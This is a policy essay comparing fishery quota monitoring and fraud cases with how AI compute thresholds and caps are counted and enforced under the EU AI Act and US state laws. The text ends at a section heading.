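### Cameras in 2025 and 2026

New Zealand finished fitting cameras to much of its inshore fleet in 2025, and the last groups of boats had to start using them on 28 May, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *On-board cameras for commercial fishing vessels*. Each boat carries two to four cameras, which send their footage over the mobile network. A computer system matches the footage to the logbook. Reviewers then watch a sample and compare it with the skipper's reports.

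New Zealand's camera programme covers only about a quarter to a third of the roughly 800 boats in the commercial fleet, though the boats it covers take about 85% of the inshore catch. *The value add of cameras*, by the industry association Seafood New Zealand, reports 219 camera units and more than 37,000 recorded fishing events between July 2024 and June 2025, with about 27% of the footage reviewed. The fisheries minister, Shane Jones, was therefore exaggerating when he said, in defence of a new bill in March 2026, that "we know every single kilo that they take" (Otago Daily Times, *Bill slammed as 'beginning of the end for our fish stocks'*).

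The cameras changed what fishermen reported. Bolger compared boats' reports after their cameras arrived with their reports from 2018 until then. The reported volume of fish thrown back had risen by 30%, and trawlers' reports of discarding undersized snapper had risen to 12.8 times the earlier level. By April 2024 the increase in total reported discards had reached 46%, according to RNZ (2024). Reports of accidentally caught dolphins were still 6.1 times as high a year later, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Dolphin reports soar as cameras increase*, which used official figures.

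Seafood New Zealand objects that such multiples can mislead, since a 950% increase might mean only about one extra fish per event. Snapper had also become much more common, so crews had more small ones to throw back. But the sixfold rise in reported dolphin captures presumably didn't happen because dolphins became easier to catch in the same few years. Most likely, many skippers hadn't reported everything they caught when nobody was watching. Reviewers still found few serious discrepancies. By February 2024 they had checked about 2,100 events and referred 41 to the compliance team, all from a small number of boats.

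Cameras have partly replaced human observers. In its report to the WCPFC, the commission that manages tuna in the western Pacific, New Zealand describes cameras as the main way it checks its surface longline and purse seine fleets. Fisheries New Zealand's *Observer Coverage Summary* shows that observer coverage fell substantially where cameras were introduced.

Jones's bill would have exempted the footage from freedom-of-information requests and fined people who leaked it up to NZ$50,000. Justice officials had told him that NZ$5,000 to NZ$10,000 would be more appropriate. He argued that fishermen, who are filmed at work and often live on board, should not have to see campaigners use the recordings. Opponents replied that the public could not then check whether the ministry acted on what its reviewers saw. In June 2026 the government postponed the bill until after the election, according to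 Greenpeace's *Jones fails to force through Fisheries Amendment Bill before election* (2026).

England is several years behind. In November 2026 the environment department announced that large pelagic trawlers, which catch mackerel, herring and other shoaling fish, would have to carry cameras from November 2028. News Anyway's *Defra to require large pelagic trawlers in English waters to carry cameras* (2026) describes a trial of nearly 18 months on one ship, the 118-metre *Frank Bonefaas*. The managing director of the ship's operator said the trial had shown that "fitting cameras is the easy bit" and that the work now was analysing the data.

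### What it costs, and who pays

Bolger put the running cost of New Zealand's cameras at about NZ$15.3 million a year for an expected 255 boats, or NZ$60,000 a boat. He thought the government could recover about NZ$10.5 million from the industry and would normally pay the rest. Savings on observers might offset up to NZ$5 million. Quota owners, not skippers, pay the industry's share through a levy, but skippers who lease their annual catch entitlement (ACE) feared that the owners would pass the cost on to them.

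*Costs of fisheries management* (Arnason, Hannesson and Schrank, 2000) compared the costs of whole management systems in three places. Management cost about 3% of the value of the landed fish in Iceland, about 10% in Norway and 15–25% in Newfoundland. Iceland had the lowest percentage and relied most on tradable quotas, but three cases are too few to show that the quotas were the reason. The percentages also depend on the value of the catch, because some costs, such as running a research ship, stay the same when that value falls.

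American law lets the federal fisheries service, NMFS, charge quota holders for the extra cost of running a quota programme, up to 3% of the value of their landed fish. According to NMFS's *Pacific Coast Groundfish Trawl Rationalization Program 2025 Cost Recovery Annual Report* (2025), this includes the extra cost of management, data collection and enforcement. Because the fees cover only extra costs, fee percentages leave out much that a study of total management costs would include.

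| US quota programme | Cost or fee as a share of landed value |
|---|---|
| Alaska crab, 2024/25 | 1.2% |
| Alaska halibut and sablefish, 2025 | 2.4% |
| Pacific coast trawl, individual quotas, 2025 calculation | 4.6% |

The crab figure comes from the Federal Register (2025), and the halibut and sablefish figure comes from NMFS's *Fisheries of the Exclusive Economic Zone Off Alaska* (2025). For the Pacific trawlers, whose fish were worth US$46.4 million, NMFS calculated a cost of US$2.11 million. The 3% cap limits the fee to about US$1.39 million, so taxpayers cover the other US$720,000. The trawler owners must also pay for an observer or a camera system on their trips.

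When the fishing industry pays a levy, it has a reason to argue for a lower one. Inside Government reports that New Zealand's government cut the annual levy from NZ$41.2 million to NZ$36.3 million for 2024/25 after fishing companies said they were struggling. The Environmental Law Initiative, a campaign group, says the levy would have been NZ$54.2 million if it had kept up with inflation. According to Scoop's *Government Faces Legal Challenge For Under-Resourcing Of Fisheries Conservation And Research*, the group went to court, claiming that the state had paid for research the industry should have funded.

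### Do the quotas work?

The best-known evidence that individual transferable quotas (ITQs) work is *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008), by Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham. "Catch shares" is a broader American term for quotas that belong to individuals or groups. The researchers collected catch records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 fisheries, of which 121 had adopted ITQs. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest recorded catch. By 2003, the proportion of collapsed fisheries was about half as high among those with ITQs as among the rest.

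Governments did not choose those 121 fisheries at random, and a country that can run ITQs is probably good at managing fish in other ways. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing ITQ fisheries with similar ones and by following the same fisheries over time, and the benefit remained. Their measure of collapse is still a weak point because it relies on catch, which can fall because the fish have gone, but also because a regulator has sensibly cut the limit or the price has dropped.

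There is stronger evidence that catch shares slow the race to fish. In *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish* (2017), Anna Birkenbach, David Kaczan and Martin Smith matched each of 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that had not, and compared the two before and after the change. On average, catch shares spread the catch over a longer season, as the theory predicts. This effect does not depend on whether the total limit is set well.

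Studies that measured the fish found limited benefits from individual transferable quotas (ITQs) and other catch shares. *Ecological Indicators Display Reduced Variation in North American Catch Share Fisheries* (Timothy Essington, 2010) examined 15 programmes and found that their main effect was to make catches and other indicators steadier from year to year, while average levels mostly changed little. *Thirty Years Later* (Cindy Chu, 2009) reviewed 20 stocks after ITQs were introduced and found that 12 increased and 8 kept declining.

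In *Can Catch Share Fisheries Better Track Management Targets?* (2012), Michael Melnychuk and colleagues came closest to separating the effects of catch shares and the overall limit. They compared 345 stocks around the world. Fishing was too heavy in 41% of the stocks where regulators limited only effort, such as days at sea, in 13% of those with a limit on the fleet's total catch, and in 9% of those where that limit was also divided into individual catch shares. Most of the difference came with the total limit. Catch shares kept catches closer to the limit, but the researchers found no effect of either measure on the amount of fish in the sea. A fishery's region explained more than any other factor they examined.

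These results support critics such as the economist Daniel Bromley, who argued in *Abdicating Responsibility* (2009) that a well-set and enforced catch limit protects fish whether or not anyone can trade it. In New Zealand, for example, fishermen had depleted the west coast snapper stock before it came under the quota system in 1986. In 2005, after almost two decades of tradable quotas, the stock was still at 8–12% of its unfished size. The government then cut the catch limit and raised the deemed values, and by 2021 the stock had recovered to about 54%.

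Even that recovery may have been partly luck. The neighbouring snapper stock also rebounded, and Fisheries New Zealand attributes the start of its recovery to several unusually good years for young fish. Defenders of ITQs can argue that trading makes strict limits easier to accept, because an owner who expects to hold his share for decades benefits if the stock grows. This is plausible, but it would mean only that tradability makes good management politically easier, not that it can replace it.

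### Who ends up with the quota

In *A Critical Review of the Individual Quota as a Device in Fisheries Management* (1986), the Canadian economist Parzival Copes warned that individual quotas would tempt fishermen to land more than they reported, which he called quota busting. Fishermen would also throw back less valuable fish to save their quota for better ones, a practice known as high-grading. Both would distort the catch records that scientists use to set the next limit, so a fishery could do worse under quotas while its official figures improved.

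Copes also worried about fairness. The buyers who can pay most for quota are often large companies with cheap credit. Iceland forbids any company and its affiliates to hold more than 12% of the combined value of all the country's quotas, which suggests that consolidation does not stop by itself.

Leasing lets people own quota without fishing. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2009), Evelyn Pinkerton and Danielle Edwards calculated that owners in British Columbia's halibut fishery leased out 79% of the quota in 2006, and that the fishermen who leased it paid most of the value of their catch in rent. Bruce Turris, a fisheries consultant who had helped design the system, disputed their analysis and said they had counted ordinary transfers between boats as leases. A similar but smaller complaint came up in New Zealand's review of deemed values, when a member of a Māori fisheries forum said that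 large quota-owning companies could get extra ACE more easily than small fishermen could, and made more money from fish on which they had paid deemed values.

Concentration helps a regulator by leaving fewer firms to inspect, but a large firm may control several of the records that the regulator is supposed to check against one another.

### When the records were false

Carlos Rafael owned one of the largest fishing businesses in the United States, in New Bedford, Massachusetts. In 2010, regulators had divided New England's catch limits for cod, haddock and other groundfish among groups of boats. Rafael also owned the company that bought the fish from his boats. When his crews caught species for which he had little quota, he had the fish recorded as haddock, which had a generous limit, in both the boat's report and the buyer's report. Prosecutors counted about 780,000 pounds (355 tonnes)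 of misreported fish between 2012 and early 2016.

Comparing the two reports could not expose him, because he wrote both. Undercover tax agents caught him after he put the business up for sale. They posed as buyers, and Rafael, who wanted a high price, explained the fraud and showed them his private accounts. He pleaded guilty in 2017. The judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison and fined him US$200,000, and in 2019 he agreed to pay a further US$3 million and leave commercial fishing permanently. Regulators later set a target of putting monitors on every groundfish trip as long as federal money paid for them.

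The Dutch fraud of the 1980s involved far more people. Fishermen sold fish outside the auctions to keep it out of the records, or sold it under the name of another species. Buyers and many local officials went along with it. The minister responsible for fisheries, Gerrit Braks, resigned in 1990 over his failure to enforce the quotas.

Inspectors and the quota-management groups of 1993 together ended the fraud. The government offered extra days at sea to fishermen who joined a group. Members signed contracts that obliged them to sell through the auctions and allowed the group to fine them, and each group had an independent chairman. If one member overfished, the others could lose part of their own catch, so they had a reason to stop him. They also knew much better than an inspector when a neighbour's boat came in with a large catch. But the government had already tightened its landing controls,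 and fishermen probably would not have accepted the groups while cheating remained safe.

In New Zealand, the dispute is over the whole national catch record. Glenn Simmons and colleagues, in *Reconstruction of Marine Fisheries Catches for New Zealand* (2016), estimated that the true catch from 1950 to 2010 was 2.7 times the reported catch. They combined official data with interviews in which fishermen and others described dumping and unreported landings. The ministry rejected the figure and said that the researchers had extrapolated from anecdotes to a whole fleet over six decades.

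Part of the criticism is fair, because an interview can show that dumping happened but is weak evidence of how many tonnes went overboard in a year. However, in an earlier camera trial, the ministry's own investigators had seen crews illegally discarding fish on most of the boats they watched, and the ministry had prosecuted nobody. Michael Heron, a senior lawyer the ministry asked to review the case, criticised how it had reached that decision. The later jump in reported discards supports Simmons's claim that fishermen had hidden a lot of dumping, but it doesn't confirm the 2.7 figure, which covers many other kinds of missing catch and decades before the cameras.

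### Peru: one fish and a few scales

All these countries are rich and had long-established fisheries ministries. Peru is poorer, but it has run quotas for the world's largest single-species fishery. Its boats catch anchoveta, a small anchovy that factories grind into fishmeal. Before 2009 the fleet raced through each year's limit in about 50 days, and boats and factories stood idle for much of the year.

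A 2008 decree gave each industrial boat a fixed percentage of the catch, starting in the main northern and central fishery in April 2009. For steel boats, the government based 60% of the share on past catches and 40% on hold capacity. Owners could not sell a quota separately from its boat, but they could use one boat to catch several boats' quotas and leave the others in port. Companies paid into a fund for crew members who lost their jobs. The fishing season more than doubled in length.

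Peru already had some of the institutions this reform needed. Its marine research institute, IMARPE, had been studying the stock since the 1960s and measured it with acoustic surveys from its own ships. The ministry had landing records and a satellite tracking system run by contractors. Since the early 2000s it had also hired private inspection companies, including the Swiss firm SGS, to watch the boats unload, and the factories paid the inspectors' fees.

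Catches were easier to count in Peru than in the Netherlands. Almost all of Peru's legal industrial catch was one species, and it had to pass over the scales of a limited number of fishmeal factories, where inspectors could stand and watch. Dutch inspectors had to tell sole from plaice in boxes at many quays.

The factories still owned the scales, and many of the factories belonged to companies that also owned boats. In 2012 reporters from IDL-Reporteros and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists compared more than 100,000 weighings with what skippers had estimated at sea. They concluded that at least 630,000 tonnes of anchoveta had gone missing between the estimates and the weighings over about two and a half years. Skippers' estimates are rough, so the total is uncertain, but honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true weight. Underweighing also let the companies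 use up less quota and pay crews for less fish.

The law also left a gap by exempting small boats from individual quotas. Their catch was supposed to be for people to eat, but some of it went to fishmeal factories. Peru had hired outside contractors for inspection and tracking, but it still needed officials willing to challenge the accuracy of a large company's weighing scales and courts that would uphold the penalty.

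### Namibia: good counting and disputed allocation

When Namibia became independent in 1990, foreign trawlers had been taking most of the fish off its coast for decades. The new government claimed a 200-mile zone, arrested Spanish trawlers that ignored it, and began issuing fishing rights and annual quotas. Holders could not freely trade them. Norway paid for research surveys and helped train officials and draft the law.

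Namibia has only two main fishing ports, Walvis Bay and Lüderitz, so a small staff of inspectors could check nearly all the landings. The government also put observers on most of the larger boats and charged the industry levies to help pay for monitoring and research. Namibia had started with almost no fisheries administration of its own, but within a few years it had a working system for counting the catch.

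Namibia's trouble came from how officials divided the catch into quotas. In November 2019 WikiLeaks published thousands of documents from Samherji, one of Iceland's largest fishing companies. Prosecutors allege that Namibian politicians and their associates steered horse mackerel quotas to Samherji's local businesses in return for bribes. The fisheries minister and the justice minister both resigned and were jailed awaiting trial. They deny the charges, and Samherji has denied paying bribes. The alleged scheme did not depend on hiding any fish. The company could land its catch openly and inspectors could weigh it correctly, because the alleged corruption was in how officials awarded the quota.

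## Compute thresholds in law and how they are administered

Administering a compute threshold requires someone to count the compute used, but not to divide a total among competing claimants. In the European Union, the developer does the counting.

The EU AI Act covers any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the law. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They use compute in three places:

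| Compute used | What follows |
|---|---|
| More than 10²³ FLOP, for a model that generates language, or images or video from text | The model probably counts as general-purpose. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and further safety duties apply. |
| More than a third of the original model's training compute, spent by another company on modifying it | The modifying company becomes the provider of the modified model. |

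The lowest figure is only a guide. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

### Estimating the compute

Suppose a company plans a language model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. It will train the model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The guidelines let the company choose its method and describe two. One starts from the size of the model and the amount of data:

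training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The company's estimate is therefore 6 operations × 10¹¹ parameters × 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, or 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula works for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and a developer who counted them all would overestimate the compute.

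The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach. If the company runs 10,000 H100 chips for 28 days at 40% utilisation, the total is 10,000 × 2.42 million seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4, or about 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This calculation uses the chip's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, which is half its peak speed for 8-bit numbers, so a developer who used the wrong speed would be off by a factor of two.

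The Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. For the estimate of 9.0 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, so the company could honestly report a number below the threshold for a model that is above it.

A 30% error in measuring training compute matters less for a threshold than it seems to. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) note that the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, and conclude that the exact method of measurement is not critical. At that rate, compute grows by 30% in about ten weeks. A similar error in a quota would be much more serious, because a holder could use 30% more than its share without anyone being able to prove it.

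### What goes into the total

The company's 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP covers only pre-training, but the Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Heim and Koessler reported that later refinement usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. At 14%, the company's total would be 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold.

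The company must also count the compute used to generate artificial training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If it uses a model to write 100 practice problems and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and research that only taught its staff how to train models better.

It can also leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. A company could train a parent with 10²⁶ FLOP and sell only a distilled model with a total of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That total would have to include the compute used to generate the parent's outputs but not the compute used to train the parent, so the distilled model could be far more capable than its reported compute suggests. The parent might fall under the Act if the company used it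 in processes essential to its products, but not if it remained a pure research model.

The rule on modification leaves another gap. If a second company uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to improve a model that took 9 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. But the second company would not normally count as a provider under the guidelines, because it used only 22% of the original amount, which is less than a third. The first company's model never crossed the threshold, so apparently neither company would have to notify anyone.

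The Commission chose a relative figure because improving a large model with a given amount of data takes more compute than improving a small one. It acknowledges that few modifications are big enough to qualify today. If the second company does not know and cannot estimate how much compute the original model took, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other.

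### Notifying the Commission, and arguing with it

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. Because companies reserve computing capacity well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training begins. Our company would therefore have to notify the Commission before the model existed, giving its estimate to two significant figures and explaining how it reached it. A company that expects to stay below the threshold must keep tracking its total for as long as it develops the model.

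The company can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It bears the burden of proving, with actual or forecast test results, that its model does not match the most advanced models. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because it regards those safeguards as part of the duties. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission intends to reject the company's case, it must first send the company a draft decision and hear its reply.

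This procedure partly makes up for an old threshold, although each case takes up officials' time. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. The Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds 10²⁵. A model that only just exceeds that figure in 2026 is far behind the leaders, so its developer should have a reasonable case.

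The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

### Duties, powers and fines

The developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The simplest way to show compliance is to follow a voluntary code of practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A developer that has not signed must show compliance another way and can expect more questions from the Commission.

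Official technical standards would give developers more certainty, because the Act presumes that anyone who follows them complies. However, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the EU market. Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

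The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The threat also depends on the chance of being caught. A 10% chance would reduce that company's expected fine to €60 million, or about a day's turnover. For a large developer, losing access to the EU market would probably be a more serious threat.

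A developer that fails to notify the Commission can also be fined, and the Commission can then classify the model on its own initiative. But it would first have to find out that the developer's compute figure was wrong or missing, and it has no independent way to measure compute.

### What enforcement there has been

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers, so he may well have seen the letters.

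One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already in use. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. As Mondaq describes them, neither set was about compute figures. Neither account mentions a fine.

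SaferAI was one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early. Soares quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI as saying that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The Commission also has to consider how the United States will react. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened to retaliate.

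### The people who do the work

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian news report drawing on Politico, says the unit has 37 officials. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported at the end of July 2026 that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

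The EU AI Office has been slow to fill its senior posts. Its safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a longtime EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the job of lead scientific adviser also stayed open long after the application deadline. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, now holds that job. The Office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts.

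Whether this is enough depends on how closely the Office wants to check what companies tell it. Forty people can read the risk reports of a dozen developers but would struggle to test every new model themselves, particularly when the companies can pay much more for the same skills. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

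### The American rules

The United States had a federal compute threshold for a little over a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. Several states have since passed their own laws.

| | Executive Order 14110 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
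|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | 10²⁶ operations, including later refinement | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test | None | Over US$500 million a year for the fullest duties | Over US$500 million a year |
| Main duties | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Publish safety measures and report incidents within 72 hours |
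| Maximum penalty | None set in the order | US$1 million per violation | US$1 million, then US$3 million for repeat violations |
| Enforcing body | Department of Commerce | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked January 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws together as a de facto national standard for safety disclosure and incident reporting.

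The US state thresholds are ten times as high as the EU's, so some models fall between them. Austria's telecommunications regulator estimates that Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Digital Magazin's *Neu: GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. That is well above the EU threshold and well below the state ones. The revenue test further limits the heaviest duties to companies that can afford lawyers and safety teams, but it also lets a well-funded new company with few customers train a very large model and avoid those duties.

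The penalties are small. A US$1 million penalty is about 26 minutes' revenue for a company that takes in US$20 billion a year. The states rely more on publicity. A company has to publish its safety plan, and if it ignores the plan, employees, journalists and the attorney general can point this out.

In November 2026, New York announced ASSET, a unit in the attorney general's office that will enforce these laws and also work on privacy, scams, cybersecurity and online safety. In California, developers send their incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles earthquakes and wildfires.

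The states can expect little technical help from the federal government. Its centre for testing AI models, now called CAISSI, receives US$10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the US centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Federal law could still override the state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In late November 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring still expected the RAISE Act to take effect on schedule, but noted that the large majorities elected to the new Congress had promised federal action on AI.

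### How a fixed number ages

If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they become ten times as large every 20 months. A threshold set at the level of the leading models therefore soon covers many models that are no longer close to the lead.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models this would be. They projected the world's total AI compute, with a median growth rate of about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models at first and 30% from 2027. They then divided the training compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

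| Training compute | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Over 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The American threshold would go from covering almost nothing to covering more models than the EU's did in 2025. If the EU's safety unit still had 40 people at the end of 2028, there would be about four models above 10²⁵ FLOP per person. The Office would not be responsible for all of these models, because some would never be sold in Europe and others might not count as general-purpose. But the count could also be too low, because the researchers used a database of notable models, which misses many lesser ones.

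Later evidence loosely fits the forecast. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months.

France and Germany have pushed the Commission to raise the threshold to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have also backed a revision. An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). By April the Commission had not committed to an update, and the threshold has so far stayed at 10²⁵.

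It is unclear whether a compute threshold should be raised or lowered over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, as Heim and Koessler point out. But there is reason to raise it if experience shows that models of a given size do little harm, or if small companies start to cross it. France and Germany are worried about the burden on companies, while someone worried about biological weapons might want a lower threshold for the same model.

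The speed of algorithmic progress is also in dispute. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), examined an earlier estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They could attribute less than a hundredfold improvement to techniques that work equally well at any scale. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. If they are right, developers with little compute have gained much less from new algorithms than the average suggests, and models far below the threshold have been catching up more slowly.

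### Compute after pre-training

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. They argued that the known relationships between compute and performance describe pre-training, and that refinement used too little compute to matter much. It would also be impractical to measure a model again every time someone refined it, which may happen many times and at many companies.

Their second reason has weakened since 2024. Developers now put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what worked. A count that omitted this could miss much of what makes a current model capable, so the EU's cumulative total has held up better than the simpler measure. The cumulative total is harder to check, however, because pre-training is usually one long run on one large cluster, while refinement can consist of many smaller jobs.

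Neither method counts inference, though a model often gives better results if it works on a problem for an hour instead of a minute.

### A first filter, or a poor proxy?

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds only as a first filter. Risk estimates and capability tests would be more informative than compute, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and the number of users is unknown before release. They think a company that crosses a threshold should have to notify the regulator and investigate the model's risks. Requirements for dealing with those risks should depend on the results. They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, as long as the regulator can lift any that prove unnecessary.

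Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, criticized compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones, and techniques applied after pre-training can greatly improve a model with little compute. She thought governments had chosen their thresholds without good evidence that danger begins there.

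Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misdescribes the existing laws, which mostly use compute to decide whom to question. This answers her complaint about harmless large models well, because their developers can contest the EU's presumption.

A compute threshold works less well as a filter for dangerous small models, because a model below it gets no closer look unless someone notices it in another way. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer cannot easily avoid a threshold, because using less compute makes the model worse. But this holds only for a given design and training method, and distillation can produce a better model from the same amount of counted compute. The EU's power to designate models below the threshold could fill this gap if the AI Office has staff available to look for them.

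Hooker proposed thresholds that change as the field advances, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. Kumar and Manning tested one moving threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which a small office could handle. But regulators would have to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. The threshold would also rise whenever someone trained a model with more compute than any before it, and a model capable of helping with a biological weapon would drop out of the rules without becoming any safer.

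Heim and Koessler suggest supplementing the compute threshold with other criteria, such as capability tests to catch the most powerful models and user numbers to catch the most widely used. This would address more of Hooker's objections than changing the compute threshold would, but it would also take more staff. A clerk can compare a reported total with 10²⁵, but judging the results of a capability test takes specialists who can tell whether a model performed badly because it lacks the skill or because the developer tested it poorly.

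## Designing a cap: the unit, the level and the division

A cap leaves less room for error than a threshold, because developers are not allowed to cross it. Its designer has to choose what to count, how much of it to allow and how to divide it. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several caps that limit very different things.

### A limit for each training run

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. It has drafted an international agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing AI systems but could not train new ones on the same scale. By April 2025, about 30 models had each used more than ten times that limit in training.

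The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *How to not build AGI*, proposes a limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) Training a state-of-the-art model already takes close to that much (Bornstein and Bedi, *AI Cap-and-Trade*, 2026), so his cap would allow today's models but block the next big increase in scale. Aguirre counts all the compute that goes into a model's output, so a developer could not escape the cap by splitting one run into stages. He also wants a speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s for models in use, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers.

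The levels are so far apart because they have different purposes. Aguirre wants a backstop against runaway progress to superintelligence. He concedes that a limit would have to be quite low to prevent less extreme systems that could still do great damage, and he would deal with those through legal liability and safety licences. MIRI's limit is that low, so it requires fewer judgements about individual models but bans a great many harmless ones.

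Aguirre would also make developers report their compute above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Each figure is a hundredth of the matching cap, so a regulator would know well in advance which developers were approaching it. *Example implementation of a gate closure*, an appendix to his essay, describes how the United States could begin. The government would ask companies, including foreign ones that do business in the country or use chips made there, to stop any run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. It would press other countries to do the same, and could lift its own pause if they refused. A licensing system would follow within about a year.

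### Chips that nobody inspects

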